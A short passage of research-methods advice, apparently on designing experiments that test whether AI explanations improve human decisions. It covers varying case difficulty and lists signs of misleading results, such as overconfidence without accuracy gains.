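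These calculations treat all cases as equally difficult. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied a lot between cars but hardly at all between people. If every driver judged the same ten trips, recruiting more drivers would not show whether the result holds for other trips. It is better to draw each person's cases from a large pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as between people.

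### Signs of a misleading result

- Nearly everyone chooses correctly without help. If the options are as far apart as 73.6% and 0%, no explanation can add much. The cases should include some close decisions and some in which people's first impression is usually wrong.
- The AI is never wrong. Any explanation that makes people more obedient will then look helpful. Recovery and relative self-reliance cannot even be calculated, since there is no wrong advice to divide by.
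- Confidence rises but accuracy does not, as happened when Cohen and colleagues added explanations to the AI's answers on visual puzzles. Confidence should go up after correct decisions and down after wrong ones, so researchers need to report it separately for each.
- The contrast always names a weak alternative, which can make poor advice look good. Including trips on which the best road is missing from the contrast would show whether people look for it.
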